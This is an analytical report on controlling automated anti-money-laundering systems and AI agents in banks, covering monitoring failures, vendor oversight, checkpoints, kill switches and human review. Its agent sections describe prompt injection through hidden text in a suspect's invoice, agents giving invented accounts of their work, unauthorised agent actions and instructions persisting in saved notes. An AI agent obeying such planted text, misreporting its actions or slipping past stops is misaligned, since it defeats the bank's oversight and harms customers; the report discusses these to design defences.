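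IT staff had foreseen problems with rejected records before the launch. In mid to late 2017, employees raised their concerns with a senior member of the Financial Crime Steering Group, which oversaw such matters. On 18 January 2018 the group agreed to a review, with results due in February. The action was then removed from the final minutes on the grounds that it had "no context" and nobody had yet substantiated the concern. The group didn't discuss the subject again until April 2019.

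Less senior staff kept trying, and in April 2018 they produced a paper warning that about 26% of transactions weren't reaching the monitoring system. A longer report described the fault almost exactly, a year before Metro found it. It pointed out that nobody compared the source database's records with the monitoring system's, so a record that failed to leave the database might "fail silently".

Another committee, the Operations Risk Board, ranked the problem fifth among its top risks in May 2018 and fourth in July. It asked a more junior member to find out from a senior colleague who should be managing the risk. By August that employee was moving to another team and taking the task with them, so the board stopped tracking it.

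Metro identified the date error on 17 April 2019, while testing an upgrade to its core banking records. It told the FCA six weeks later and corrected the feed on 21 July, about three years after the error began. Rejected transaction records fell from 1,352,665 in July to 438 in August. Metro didn't start a daily comparison of the records sent and received until 17 December 2020. The FCA fined it £16,675,200, after a 30% discount for settling.

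The warning went no further than the Steering Group in January 2018. The group wanted evidence but dropped the review that could have supplied it. If the error affected transactions at a steady rate, about 22 million of the 46.5 million unmonitored transactions took place after that meeting. A second attempt ended when it was later handed to a junior employee. Metro has been unable to identify anyone responsible before January 2020 for making sure the monitoring system received complete data.

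The committee had some reason to doubt the staff's figures, which were too high because the rejected records included internal bookkeeping entries that didn't need monitoring. But the right response was to recount the records without those entries.

The harm may also have been smaller than the figure of 60 million transactions suggests. Metro's look-back led to 153 more suspicious activity reports and 43 account closure notices. The bank had already filed 1,403 reports on customers in the same review, so it had found much of the suspicious activity in other ways or at other times.

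Metro needed someone to order a repair, since a kill switch would only have left more transactions unmonitored.

### When another company runs the software

The Central Bank of Ireland found that when Coinbase Europe's sister company discovered the faults in 2021 and 2022, it took no steps to inform the Irish firm. The subject first came up on 30 November 2022, as one line in a presentation at a group compliance meeting. An Irish employee who attended couldn't recall any discussion of it.

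On 6 February 2023 the sister company asked permission to load some alerts onto a review platform and attached a detailed document about the look-back. The document contained enough to reveal the failure, but the Irish firm didn't ask for details until May. Updates to its board in July and on 19 October covered only the backlog of alerts. The board heard about the failure on 27 October, 26 months after the first fault was discovered.

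The attachment, like Knight Capital's 97 emails, contained a warning but didn't look like one. A supplier should report a fault separately, to a named person at the bank who has to acknowledge it. Duffus and May recommend contracts that require the supplier to promptly report incidents and changes to the model, let the bank see the model and its data, and pass on complaints that suggest a fault.

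If a vendor runs the system, the bank needs a contractual right to order a stop and a deadline for the vendor to carry it out. If the vendor has four hours to respond, a fault that wrongly freezes 300 accounts an hour could freeze 1,200 more before the deadline. The vendor must be able to stop the service for one bank alone, or it may hesitate to act for fear of disrupting its other clients. If the bank can cancel the software's login, it can act without waiting for the vendor.

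Under the EU regulation, a firm that outsources AML work will remain fully liable for it. The firm must regularly check the provider's work and be able to show its supervisor that it understands the reasons behind that work. It may not outsource approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. The outsourcing rules don't expressly require a right to stop the provider's software, so a bank has to negotiate one.

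### Protecting people who object

Some of the people who receive a warning have reasons to play it down. Stopping the system gives the head of the alert team thousands of extra alerts to read, and it may embarrass the manager who chose the software. The EU regulation requires firms to have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest in AML work. A simple procedure would be to send a copy of every fault ticket to someone whose budget and bonus don't depend on the system.

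The regulation gives the compliance officer considerable independence. She can report directly to the management body, and the firm must protect her from retaliation and keep commercial interests from unduly influencing her decisions. If the firm removes her, it must tell the supervisor whether the decision relates to her AML duties.

The compliance officer is responsible for the controls, so a warning about the software may be a criticism of her own work. Analysts need someone else they can warn. The head of audit also has direct access to the management body, and under European Banking Authority guidelines the compliance officer can't also be head of audit, according to PayTechLaw's *EBA Guidelines*. Small firms may combine the compliance officer's role with that of the compliance manager, which leaves staff with one fewer person to turn to.

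The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which covers the prevention of money laundering, protects analysts who object (EUR-Lex, 2024). Firms must set up internal reporting channels. Under the AML directive, supervisors must run external ones (Springlex, 2024). The EU's new AML authority must also have channels for reports about banks and other financial institutions (Better Regulation).

These channels are too slow for a live fault, because the Whistleblower Directive gives a firm up to three months after acknowledging a report to tell the employee what it has done. They are more useful against a problem like Metro's, which managers left unresolved for years. Analysts who use the ordinary route must also be protected when they make honest mistakes. If the bank in the example disciplines analysts for their 40 mistaken stops a year, they may hesitate when one of the two real faults appears.

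## Checks before an AI agent acts, and how to stop one

Most of the controls described so far suit software that makes one kind of decision, such as freezing an account or closing an alert. An AI agent may run the whole investigation. It opens the alert, collects the customer's records, writes up the case, and closes it or escalates it to a person. It chooses many of these steps as it goes, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

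### What changes when an agent investigates

An agent's early mistake can undermine every later step. For example, an agent investigating cash deposits by Ana Duarte, a restaurant owner, might retrieve the records of a different Ana Duarte. It would find no card takings, conclude that the restaurant is a front, and write a persuasive case for freezing the account. Every later step makes sense given those records, so a reviewer who reads only the finished case may find nothing wrong with it.

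Small error rates also add up. If an investigation has six steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all six right about 89% of the time (0.98^6). At 95% per step, that falls to about 74%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that later steps don't correct them, so the real rates could be higher.

Banks can run many copies of an agent at once, and the copies share the same faults. Suppose 50 copies each finish 12 alerts an hour. If the document store fails and the agent treats receipts it can't open as missing, the copies could mishandle up to 600 alerts an hour. An analyst who made the same mistake would get through about six alerts in that time.

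An agent also needs logins to other systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes the ability to update a customer database or make a payment as both useful and risky. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his personal AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system didn't check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and couldn't restore it. A bank takes the same risk if it tells an agent to close only minor alerts but gives it a login that can close any alert.

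### What banks have deployed

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, said in June 2026 that financial firms were already using agents for fraud detection and customer service, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the FSB also said firms use AI in AML work, but that statement was about AI in general rather than agents. Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI* reports that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, has described early uses of agents at its member firms.

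DBS, OCBC and UOB are redesigning customer checks and compliance work around AI agents, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*. The same article quotes a manager at Fenergo, who says many banks are still running AI pilots in controlled environments, and since Fenergo sells compliance software, he has little commercial reason to understate banks' progress.

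It is unclear from these statements how much the agents may do alone. "Fraud detection" could mean anything from collecting documents to freezing an account, so the statements are weak evidence that banks commonly let agents close AML alerts or freeze accounts without human involvement.

### Singapore's checkpoint

On 3 July 2026 MAS, Singapore's central bank, published a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). MAS wrote it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The paper proposes a checkpoint between an AI agent and the systems it acts on.

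Before each action, the agent declares what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The checkpoint first confirms that the agent is on the bank's register. It then compares the proposal with the bank's rulebook, which can include laws, internal policies and the limits of the agent's own mandate. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* gives the four possible outcomes:

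- deny: the checkpoint refuses the action
- escalate: a person decides
- auto-execute: the action goes ahead
- observe: the action goes ahead, and the checkpoint flags it for monitoring

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists the five factors that guide the choice: how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Some of the rules are exact, such as a spending limit, while others involve judgement, such as whether the evidence is good enough.

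The checkpoint records every decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Each entry includes the agent's declaration, the rules applied, the outcome and the time each stage took.

According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can build the checkpoint in two ways. The agent can produce the declaration before each action, or a gateway can intercept the requests the agent sends to other systems. The gateway seems safer for AML because it still works if the agent fails to declare something.

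The agent's declaration may also be false. Boksic reports that the white paper warns that an attacker could instruct the agent to produce a consistent but invented account of its work. AML agents are especially vulnerable because they read documents that suspects supply. A launderer could send an invoice with a line of tiny white text telling the agent that the compliance team has already approved the payment. The bank therefore needs its own record of which files the agent opened and what it sent. Boksic's employer sells software that keeps such records, but the white paper's warning supports him on this point.

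SAFR isn't supervisory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). Singapore banks don't have to follow it, although MAS's separate AI guidelines do cover agents. Companies have tried the framework on payments, wealth management and client work. The use closest to AML, mentioned in A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control*, is an agent that reviews documents and writes structured compliance assessments. How well the checkpoint would handle alerts and freezes can therefore only be inferred for now.

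### An agent proposes to close an alert

Suppose a restaurant owner is laundering drug money, and an agent reads his file and proposes to close his alert because his deposits are consistent with a few busy weekends. The checkpoint confirms that the agent is authorized to handle cash alerts of this size. It also applies fixed rules. For example, the agent must have opened the restaurant's card sales records, and it may not close an alert on a customer who has an unresolved sanctions match or whom the bank has reported before.

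The closure can do lasting harm, even though it looks almost harmless when judged by the five factors. Staff can reopen the alert, and no customer loses access to money, but the owner keeps depositing cash, and the money may be gone by the time anyone looks again. If the bank measures reversibility by whether staff can change the alert's status, it will let nearly every closure through. A better measure is how much money could leave the account before someone is likely to review it.

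If the owner's file satisfies every rule, the checkpoint closes the alert. The checkpoint has confirmed that the agent was allowed to close the alert and had opened the required records, but not that busy weekends explain the cash. The bank therefore still has to sample closed alerts at random, including those the checkpoint didn't flag.

The triage system that Torres and colleagues tested on synthetic data checks the reasoning more directly. It retrieves evidence for the language model to use, then runs counterfactual checks, which change a fact and test whether the answer changes sensibly. If the agent recommends closing the owner's alert because his card takings are high, the check might cut those takings by 90%. If the agent still recommends closure for the same reason, it probably didn't rely on the takings, and the checkpoint could send the case to an analyst.

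This check would be a useful addition to the rulebook, but an agent can be consistent and still be wrong. If the owner has inflated his card takings with fake sales, the agent may respond sensibly to every change and still clear him. A bank can't learn from tests on synthetic data how often its own customers would get away with that. The check also requires running the model at least twice per case, so a bank might use it only for closures involving large sums.

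### An agent proposes a freeze

On a Friday evening, an agent proposes to freeze Duarte's business account. The freeze could stop eleven people's wages, so the checkpoint sends the proposal to a person. According to Boksic, the white paper says escalation today is often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. A proposed freeze needs a named reviewer, a time limit and a default action if nobody answers.

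The money could leave the account while the reviewer is deciding. To prevent this, the agent's mandate could let it hold the $28,000 transfer at once but only propose the wider freeze. If nobody answers in time, the proposed freeze lapses and the held payment goes to a manager. Duarte can still pay her staff while the suspicious transfer is on hold.

The reviewer should open the original records as well as the agent's case, or she won't notice that the records belong to a different person named Ana Duarte. Her review also matters legally in Britain because, under the reasoning in *Shah*, a case written by an agent isn't a suspicion until a person has considered it. The staff who answer Duarte's calls shouldn't be able to read the agent's declaration, because it may reveal that the bank suspects laundering.

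The table gives an invented policy for an agent with the necessary authority. A possible sanctions match would follow the stricter rules described earlier.

| Proposed action | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's records | Execute | Only records relevant to the alert |
| Close a minor alert | Execute the next morning | Analysts read a random sample |
| Close an alert on a customer the bank has reported before | Send to a person | She reads the earlier report |
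| Hold one payment | Execute and flag | An analyst reviews it within the time limit |
| Freeze an account | Send to a person | The proposal lapses if nobody answers |
| Lift an ordinary freeze | Send to a person | She checks the original records |
| Lift a sanctions freeze | Refuse | The sanctions team handles it |

The agent may impose a hold by itself but may not lift a freeze, because someone could use a forged document to trick it into releasing money. This restriction makes innocent customers wait longer.

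### When supervisors want a person to approve

FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report for 2026. FINRA's announcement of the report lists risks from AI agents, including that they may act "without human validation and approval", that they may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that their work may be hard to audit when it takes many steps.

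FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. For example, an experienced analyst may know that cash deposits from local restaurants jump every June because of a street festival, but an agent would not have that explanation unless someone had recorded it in the customer's file.

According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA also describes how firms can monitor generative AI in general by logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people check regularly for errors or bias. With such logs, a bank could find every case that a faulty version of an agent had handled.

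According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also says more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. The June draft had suggested treating AI as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped that phrase and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

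A new employee told to reduce the number of open alerts would probably realise that her manager doesn't want her to close them all unread. An agent might not, so the bank has to build that limit into the checkpoint.

The FSB also says an agent's abilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts (reported in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). A bank that approved an agent to read files shouldn't rely on that approval after giving it a payment tool. The simplest rule is to treat the changed agent as a new one, with no authority to act until someone has tested it again.

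None of this binds a bank directly. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a presentation on the draft, describes the practices as a reference for boards and senior managers rather than an international standard. Each bank has to choose its own triggers. A freeze is an obvious trigger because it harms the customer immediately. Closing an alert is easier to overlook, so a bank that bases its triggers only on harm to customers could let an agent repeatedly close alerts about real launderers.

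### Does approval remove the gain in speed?

Banks use agents because they are fast, and requiring a person to approve every action could cancel much of that advantage. Suppose an agent proposes to close 3,000 alerts a day. The bank could send analysts the 5% that meet a trigger, plus another 100 chosen at random.

- An analyst reviews every closure for ten minutes: 3,000 × 10 minutes = 500 hours a day
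- An analyst takes three minutes because the agent has prepared the file: 150 hours
- An analyst fully reviews only the triggered and random cases: 250 × 10 minutes = about 42 hours

So the objection is right about human approval of every action, but not about a checkpoint that handles most proposals without a human. In this example the bank keeps more than 90% of the saving. The triggers will miss some bad closures, but the bank can estimate how many from the random cases if the analysts recognise the bad closures among them.

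Speed also matters less for closures than for payments. No customer is waiting for an alert to close, so the bank gains almost nothing by closing it in two seconds instead of the next morning. The main benefit of using the agent is the staff time it saves, which a delay doesn't reduce. A bank can therefore keep all the day's closures pending overnight. If someone discovers a fault at 4 p.m., staff can cancel every closure the agent has proposed since the morning.

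A freeze is more urgent because the money may leave within seconds. Even so, the agent can hold one payment immediately while a person considers the rest.

Another option is to have AI monitor the agents. The FSB's June draft pointed banks towards this because of the limits of human review at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A second model could read all 3,000 cases, but if it has the same weakness with restaurants as the first, it will approve the same mistakes. It might also accept the same forged invoice as real. Fixed rules are safer for deciding what an agent may do, and a second model is more useful for picking out weak cases for analysts to read.

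### Stopping the agent from outside

The easiest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. But an agent in the middle of a task may not process the message until it has finished, and its other copies may never receive it. Banks also have reason not to rely on agents to obey. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that agents have repeatedly taken unauthorised actions, both in safety tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

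An effective stop uses systems that the agent can't change. Staff first set the checkpoint to refuse every request from the agent, which takes seconds. If a gateway enforces the refusal, the agent can keep running and producing requests, but none of them reaches the account system.

Staff then have to find all the copies of the agent. Banks often use a scheduler, a program that starts copies and replaces any that crash. If staff shut down the copies before the scheduler, it may start new ones. An agent may also have given part of its work to a helper agent with a separate identity. The register should link each helper to the agent that started it, so that blocking one blocks both.

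Even a few copies left running can do a lot of damage. If a stop on Friday evening reaches 48 of the 50 copies, the other two can together still finish 24 alerts an hour, or 1,440 by Monday morning, 60 hours later.

Staff should next cancel queued actions, including freezes that an analyst has approved but that haven't taken effect. They should return pending closures to the analysts as open alerts. They should also look for tasks that the agent has passed to other systems.

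Withdrawing the agent's credentials protects the bank if a request bypasses the checkpoint. This is much easier if the agent has its own login. If it shares one with the program that sends the night's payments, staff may reasonably hesitate to cancel that login because doing so would also stop the payments. The block at the checkpoint should stay in place until any active sessions have expired.

Before deleting anything, staff should save the agent's state: its instructions, the model version, the records it has read, its unfinished tasks and any notes it keeps between cases. They need this to find half-finished work, since an agent stopped midway might have raised Duarte's risk rating without recording why. If staff pause the copies instead of closing them, they can save all this while the checkpoint blocks any action. If an agent may be sending customer data outside the bank, staff should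 cut its network access before saving anything.

Suppliers are starting to build such stops into their products. Fiserv, which sells banking software, launched its agentOS system in May 2026 with kill switches and human approval. PYMNTS reported in August that two institutions were running it in beta. The bank should still be able to cancel the agents' logins itself, in case the built-in switch fails.

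When the bank restarts the agent, it shouldn't automatically restore the agent's saved notes. If a forged invoice put a false instruction into them, the restarted agent would read it and make the same mistake again.

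## Whether human review catches serious machine errors

Nearly every control described so far relies on an analyst to notice the machine's mistake and then lift the freeze, reopen the alert or reject the agent's proposal. Analysts also make mistakes, so a review can leave a bank with more wrong decisions than it had before.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its decisions wrong. Reviewers catch a share c of those wrong decisions, but they also wrongly overturn a share w of the right ones. The errors left after review are the machine's mistakes that reviewers missed, plus the right decisions that they spoiled:

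Error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

In an invented example, the machine is wrong 5% of the time. Reviewers catch 60% of its errors and overturn 5% of its correct decisions.

- Machine errors missed: 5% × 40% = 2%
- Right decisions overturned: 95% × 5% = 4.75%
- Error after review: 6.75%, up from 5%

These reviewers see nineteen correct decisions for every wrong one, so wrongly overturning even a small share of the correct ones (w) adds many errors. Review reduces the number of errors only if w is below ec / (1 − e), which here is about 3.2%.

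Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. If each machine error does harm A and each wrongly overturned decision does harm B, review helps when ecA is greater than (1 − e)wB. The table applies this to the earlier examples of holds and closures, again assuming reviewers catch 60% of the machine's errors.

| Decision under review | Share wrong | Highest acceptable w if both errors do equal harm | Highest acceptable w after weighting the harm |
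|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hold | 98% | No limit | 24%, if a wrongful hold costs $40 and a wrongful release $5,000 |
| Automatic closure | 0.4% | 0.24% | 12%, if missing a launderer does 50 times the harm of reopening an innocent alert |

Holds are wrong so often that almost any review reduces the number of errors, though careless reviewers could still do net harm by releasing too many illicit payments. Reviewers of closures will almost certainly add more errors than they remove, but the review may still be worthwhile because most of the added errors only waste an analyst's time.

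### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias lowers c. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an analyst leaves a launderer's alert closed because it scored 0.04. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when an analyst confirms Ana Duarte's freeze with the restaurant's till receipts in front of her.

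Some people have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. After seeing a tool make mistakes, they discount its advice even when it is more accurate than they are, which raises w.

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may only replace missed errors with wrongly overturned decisions. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who overturned 20% of its decisions at random would correct 20% of its errors but also reverse 20% of its right decisions, raising the error rate to 23%. To reduce errors, she would have to be more than nineteen times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

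Knowing a little about AI may not help reviewers catch its errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did a national security identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The participants were members of the public, and the experiment compared people with different backgrounds instead of training anyone. Still, a bank that gives its analysts a short course on AI should check whether they trust the software more afterwards.

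### Fraud analysts and a risk score

The experiments closest to AML review come from fraud control. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional fraud analysts real orders from an online retailer, all from the range in which the retailer's model was unsure. Half the orders were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 orders from the order details alone, then 200 with the model's score added, then 300 with each of three methods of explaining the score.

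When the analysts saw the score, their average time per order fell from 60 seconds to 45, and their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about what they would have achieved by tossing a coin. The share of frauds they caught fell from 36% to 25%. The evidence is weak because there were only 200 orders in each condition. The drop in accuracy passed a lenient statistical test (p = 0.08), but the drop in frauds caught didn't. Explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but that improvement could also be due to chance.

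In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, and found that the score helped. They kept the real share of fraud among such orders, 15%, and used 500 orders in each condition. Analysts could also pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

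| | Order details only | With the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Legitimate orders refused | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Orders passed to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Average time | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |

These figures allow a rough test of the formula. A machine that approved every one of these orders would be wrong about 15% of the time. Analysts who see the score catch about 49% of those errors but refuse 12% of the legitimate orders, so their review would raise the error rate to 17.8%.

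The analysts' review probably saved the retailer money even though it increased the number of mistakes, and the retailer cares more about the money. Amarasinghe and colleagues weighted the errors so that approving a fraud cost nearly four times as much as refusing a legitimate order of the same value. With this weighting, the analysts' mistakes cost 8.9% of the possible revenue with the score and 9.5% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Approving every order would have cost about 13%, if the fraudulent orders were as large on average as the legitimate ones.

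None of the three explanation methods improved the analysts' decisions, and explanations slowed them down. The analysts performed about as well with fake explanations built from random or irrelevant details, such as the last digits of an internet address. But the real explanations made them more confident. With one method, they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. A bank that surveys its analysts about whether explanations help could therefore be misled.

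The two experiments may have produced different results because their samples contained different proportions of fraud. In both, analysts approved about four in five orders when the score was on screen. That approval rate does limited damage when 15% of orders are fraudulent, but much more when half are. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts may have done badly on the balanced sample because they expected the usual amount of fraud. Both teams also showed the conditions in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

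Neither experiment shows whether analysts would catch a serious error in a high-confidence prediction. The model's predictions were uncertain for almost all these orders, but the worst errors by a bank's model may have a score of 0.99.

### AML analysts and useful alerts

Studies of AML analysts describe how they work more than how often they are right. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that stopped letting a model close alerts and instead showed investigators the model's risk rating for each alert: high, medium or low. One investigator said that knowing the rating "absolutely influences" how they would treat an alert. Another worried that it might create a mental bias. The study didn't check whether the investigators' decisions were correct.

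Some analysts may not be looking for the machine's mistakes. In interviews for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a bank explained that its monitoring analysts generally don't assess the quality of the model's output, because separate quality assurance analysts do that. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the bank can't count the monitoring analysts' agreement as evidence that the model works.

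In one month of live use at OCBC, a Singapore bank, the money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* raised yield from 61% to 89%. Three full-time analysts reviewed the alerts, and yield is the share they confirmed as mules. The analysts decide which alerts count as correct, so yield can't reveal their errors and may even rise because of them.

If 242 of the month's 302 alerts really concerned mules, analysts who made no mistakes would report a yield of 80%. If they instead wrongly confirmed 27 of the 60 innocent customers as mules, they would report 269 mules and a yield of 89%. The system would look better because the analysts had missed nearly half of its errors. Nothing suggests that this happened at OCBC, but the reported yield would be the same if it had.

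Yield also excludes mules who never reach an analyst. In a test on past cases, about one mule in five scored below the alert threshold. The bank had set the threshold partly to match its analysts' capacity, which was roughly 100 cases a week out of the 20,000 to 30,000 that the model scored.

The OCBC analysts also read a language model's summary of each alert. When the bank tested three such models, one of their most common faults was exaggerating how much a fact had contributed to the score, occasionally by a factor of ten. The analysts said the summaries reduced their mental effort, but that doesn't show that the summaries led them to the right answer. All 20 alerts in the test concerned confirmed mules, so the test couldn't show whether a persuasive summary would lead an analyst to treat an innocent customer as a mule.

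### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence on whether reviewers catch errors. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children. If the estimated risk that the children would be removed from home was high enough, an investigation was "mandatory" unless a supervisor agreed not to investigate. For some time, the system misread part of the data, often as zero, which made some of the scores wrong.

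De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores that staff should have seen. Staff investigated 66% of cases that the system showed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, staff were about as likely to investigate regardless of the score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

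Later home visits suggest that these overrides were sound. Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The staff still followed many wrong scores. They overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, so they were only moderately more likely to override a label when it was wrong. These figures give a crude estimate of c and w, because an investigation wasn't always the best choice even when a high score was correct. Staff also had to consider what the caller said and how many investigators were free.

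Staff could hear the call and look up the family's records, which still showed past cases when the score treated them as if they had never happened. Most staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that this access and experience both helped, but they couldn't test either because they studied the fault after it happened. Banks should worry especially about losing that experience, since analysts who join after AI is introduced may never learn to investigate without it.

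### When a person and a machine do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's answer. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

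The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the machine performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the machine did, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the machine's own. Showing explanations or the machine's confidence made no significant difference.

One team of researchers got both results with similar screens and an equally accurate machine:

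| Task | Machine alone | Person alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

Human review raised the machine's error rate from 27% to 31% for hotel reviews and cut it to 10% for bird identification. People who know birds can probably also tell when the machine has misidentified one.

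Results varied enormously across the 106 experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular bank. The experiments also predate the AI agents that banks are now trying. As the software improves, more AML work may come to resemble the hotel reviews, where people were worse than the machine and couldn't tell when to overrule it. But banks can't always use the machine alone, because European law will require a person to take part in some decisions. For those decisions, the relevant comparison is between a person using AI and a person working unaided, and AI helped on average.

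A more fundamental objection is that requiring human oversight can itself cause harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people can't reliably correct inaccurate or unfair algorithms, and that requiring them to try gives agencies a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a flawed system because somebody will check it, and avoid responsibility for the harm the system causes. The paper concerns governments, but a bank could do the same with an account-freezing system that it wouldn't run without human review.

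Allegheny County is a partial counterexample, since its staff limited the damage from a faulty system. The critique still seems right about the burden of proof. A bank that cites its reviewers to justify a risky system should know how many errors they catch.

Reviewers' access to independent information probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. The county's staff had the caller's account and the original records. The fraud analysts mostly had the same order details as the model, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts and the model relied on the same signals. An analyst who calls Duarte or checks her card takings has independent information, as the county's staff did, but one who reads only a score and a summary of it does not. Reviewers also cannot catch errors in transactions that never reach them, as happened at Metro Bank.

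Time affects whether the analyst uses that information. Earlier studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that people may rely more on a machine when tasks are complex or time is short. The fraud analysts spent about a minute on each order, which is enough to compare two addresses but not to call a customer. A ten-minute AML review allows more checking, but not if the check depends on invoices that take a day to arrive.

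How often the machine is wrong also affects whether reviewers catch its errors. If most holds are wrong, an analyst expects to release them and may miss the rare illicit payment. When nearly all the machine's decisions are right, she gets used to agreeing with them. A bank therefore can't assume that reviewers who do well on one queue will do well on another.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A person in a hurry can dismiss a warning to review a decision, but a hard limit stops the action whatever that person thinks. Citigroup's London trading business had both on 2 May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion.

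The trader had typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Another field should then have shown the value of the order, but a data feed had failed, so the system used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader took this as confirmation. According to the FCA, other fields showed the true value, but the trader checked only the one that repeated the mistaken entry, which provided no independent information.

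The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Because the feed had failed, the warning about the order's total value showed only that the total "cannot be found". The trader overrode every dismissible warning with one click. A final window showed the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the 711 messages came from hard limits. These limits stopped $248 billion of the order, so the final window showed a smaller total. Later automatic controls stopped or suspended most of the rest, and about $1.4 billion of shares had traded by the time the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

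The hard limits still let $196 billion through because they applied to each company's shares separately. Each of the 291 remaining orders was below the $2 billion limit, and they averaged about $670 million. The London desk had no hard limit on the total, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

Traders had little chance of reading the warnings properly. After an incident in November 2020, another trader had said that the warning windows appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. That year Citigroup's auditors also found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Two other teams were supposed to watch the order as it ran. One received 284 alerts about it and escalated none, much as Knight Capital's staff had ignored their emails. The other team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, raised the problem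 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader found the mistake by looking at a separate system that measured the desk's risk. That system should have shown a holding of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a growing $800 million position in the opposite direction. Unlike the first check, it didn't depend on the number in the wrong field.

An AML system could use hard limits for errors that a simple rule can identify, such as too many freezes in an hour. It could also require the analyst to type the customer's date of birth from the original record before confirming a freeze, which is harder to do without looking than clicking "OK". But no numerical limit will detect a case where the amount is right and the customer is the wrong Ana Duarte. Hard limits also become ineffective if nobody reviews them. Citigroup loosened an automatic control on price movements from 5% to 15%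 at the start of the pandemic and left it there for two years.

### Measuring reviewers with known errors

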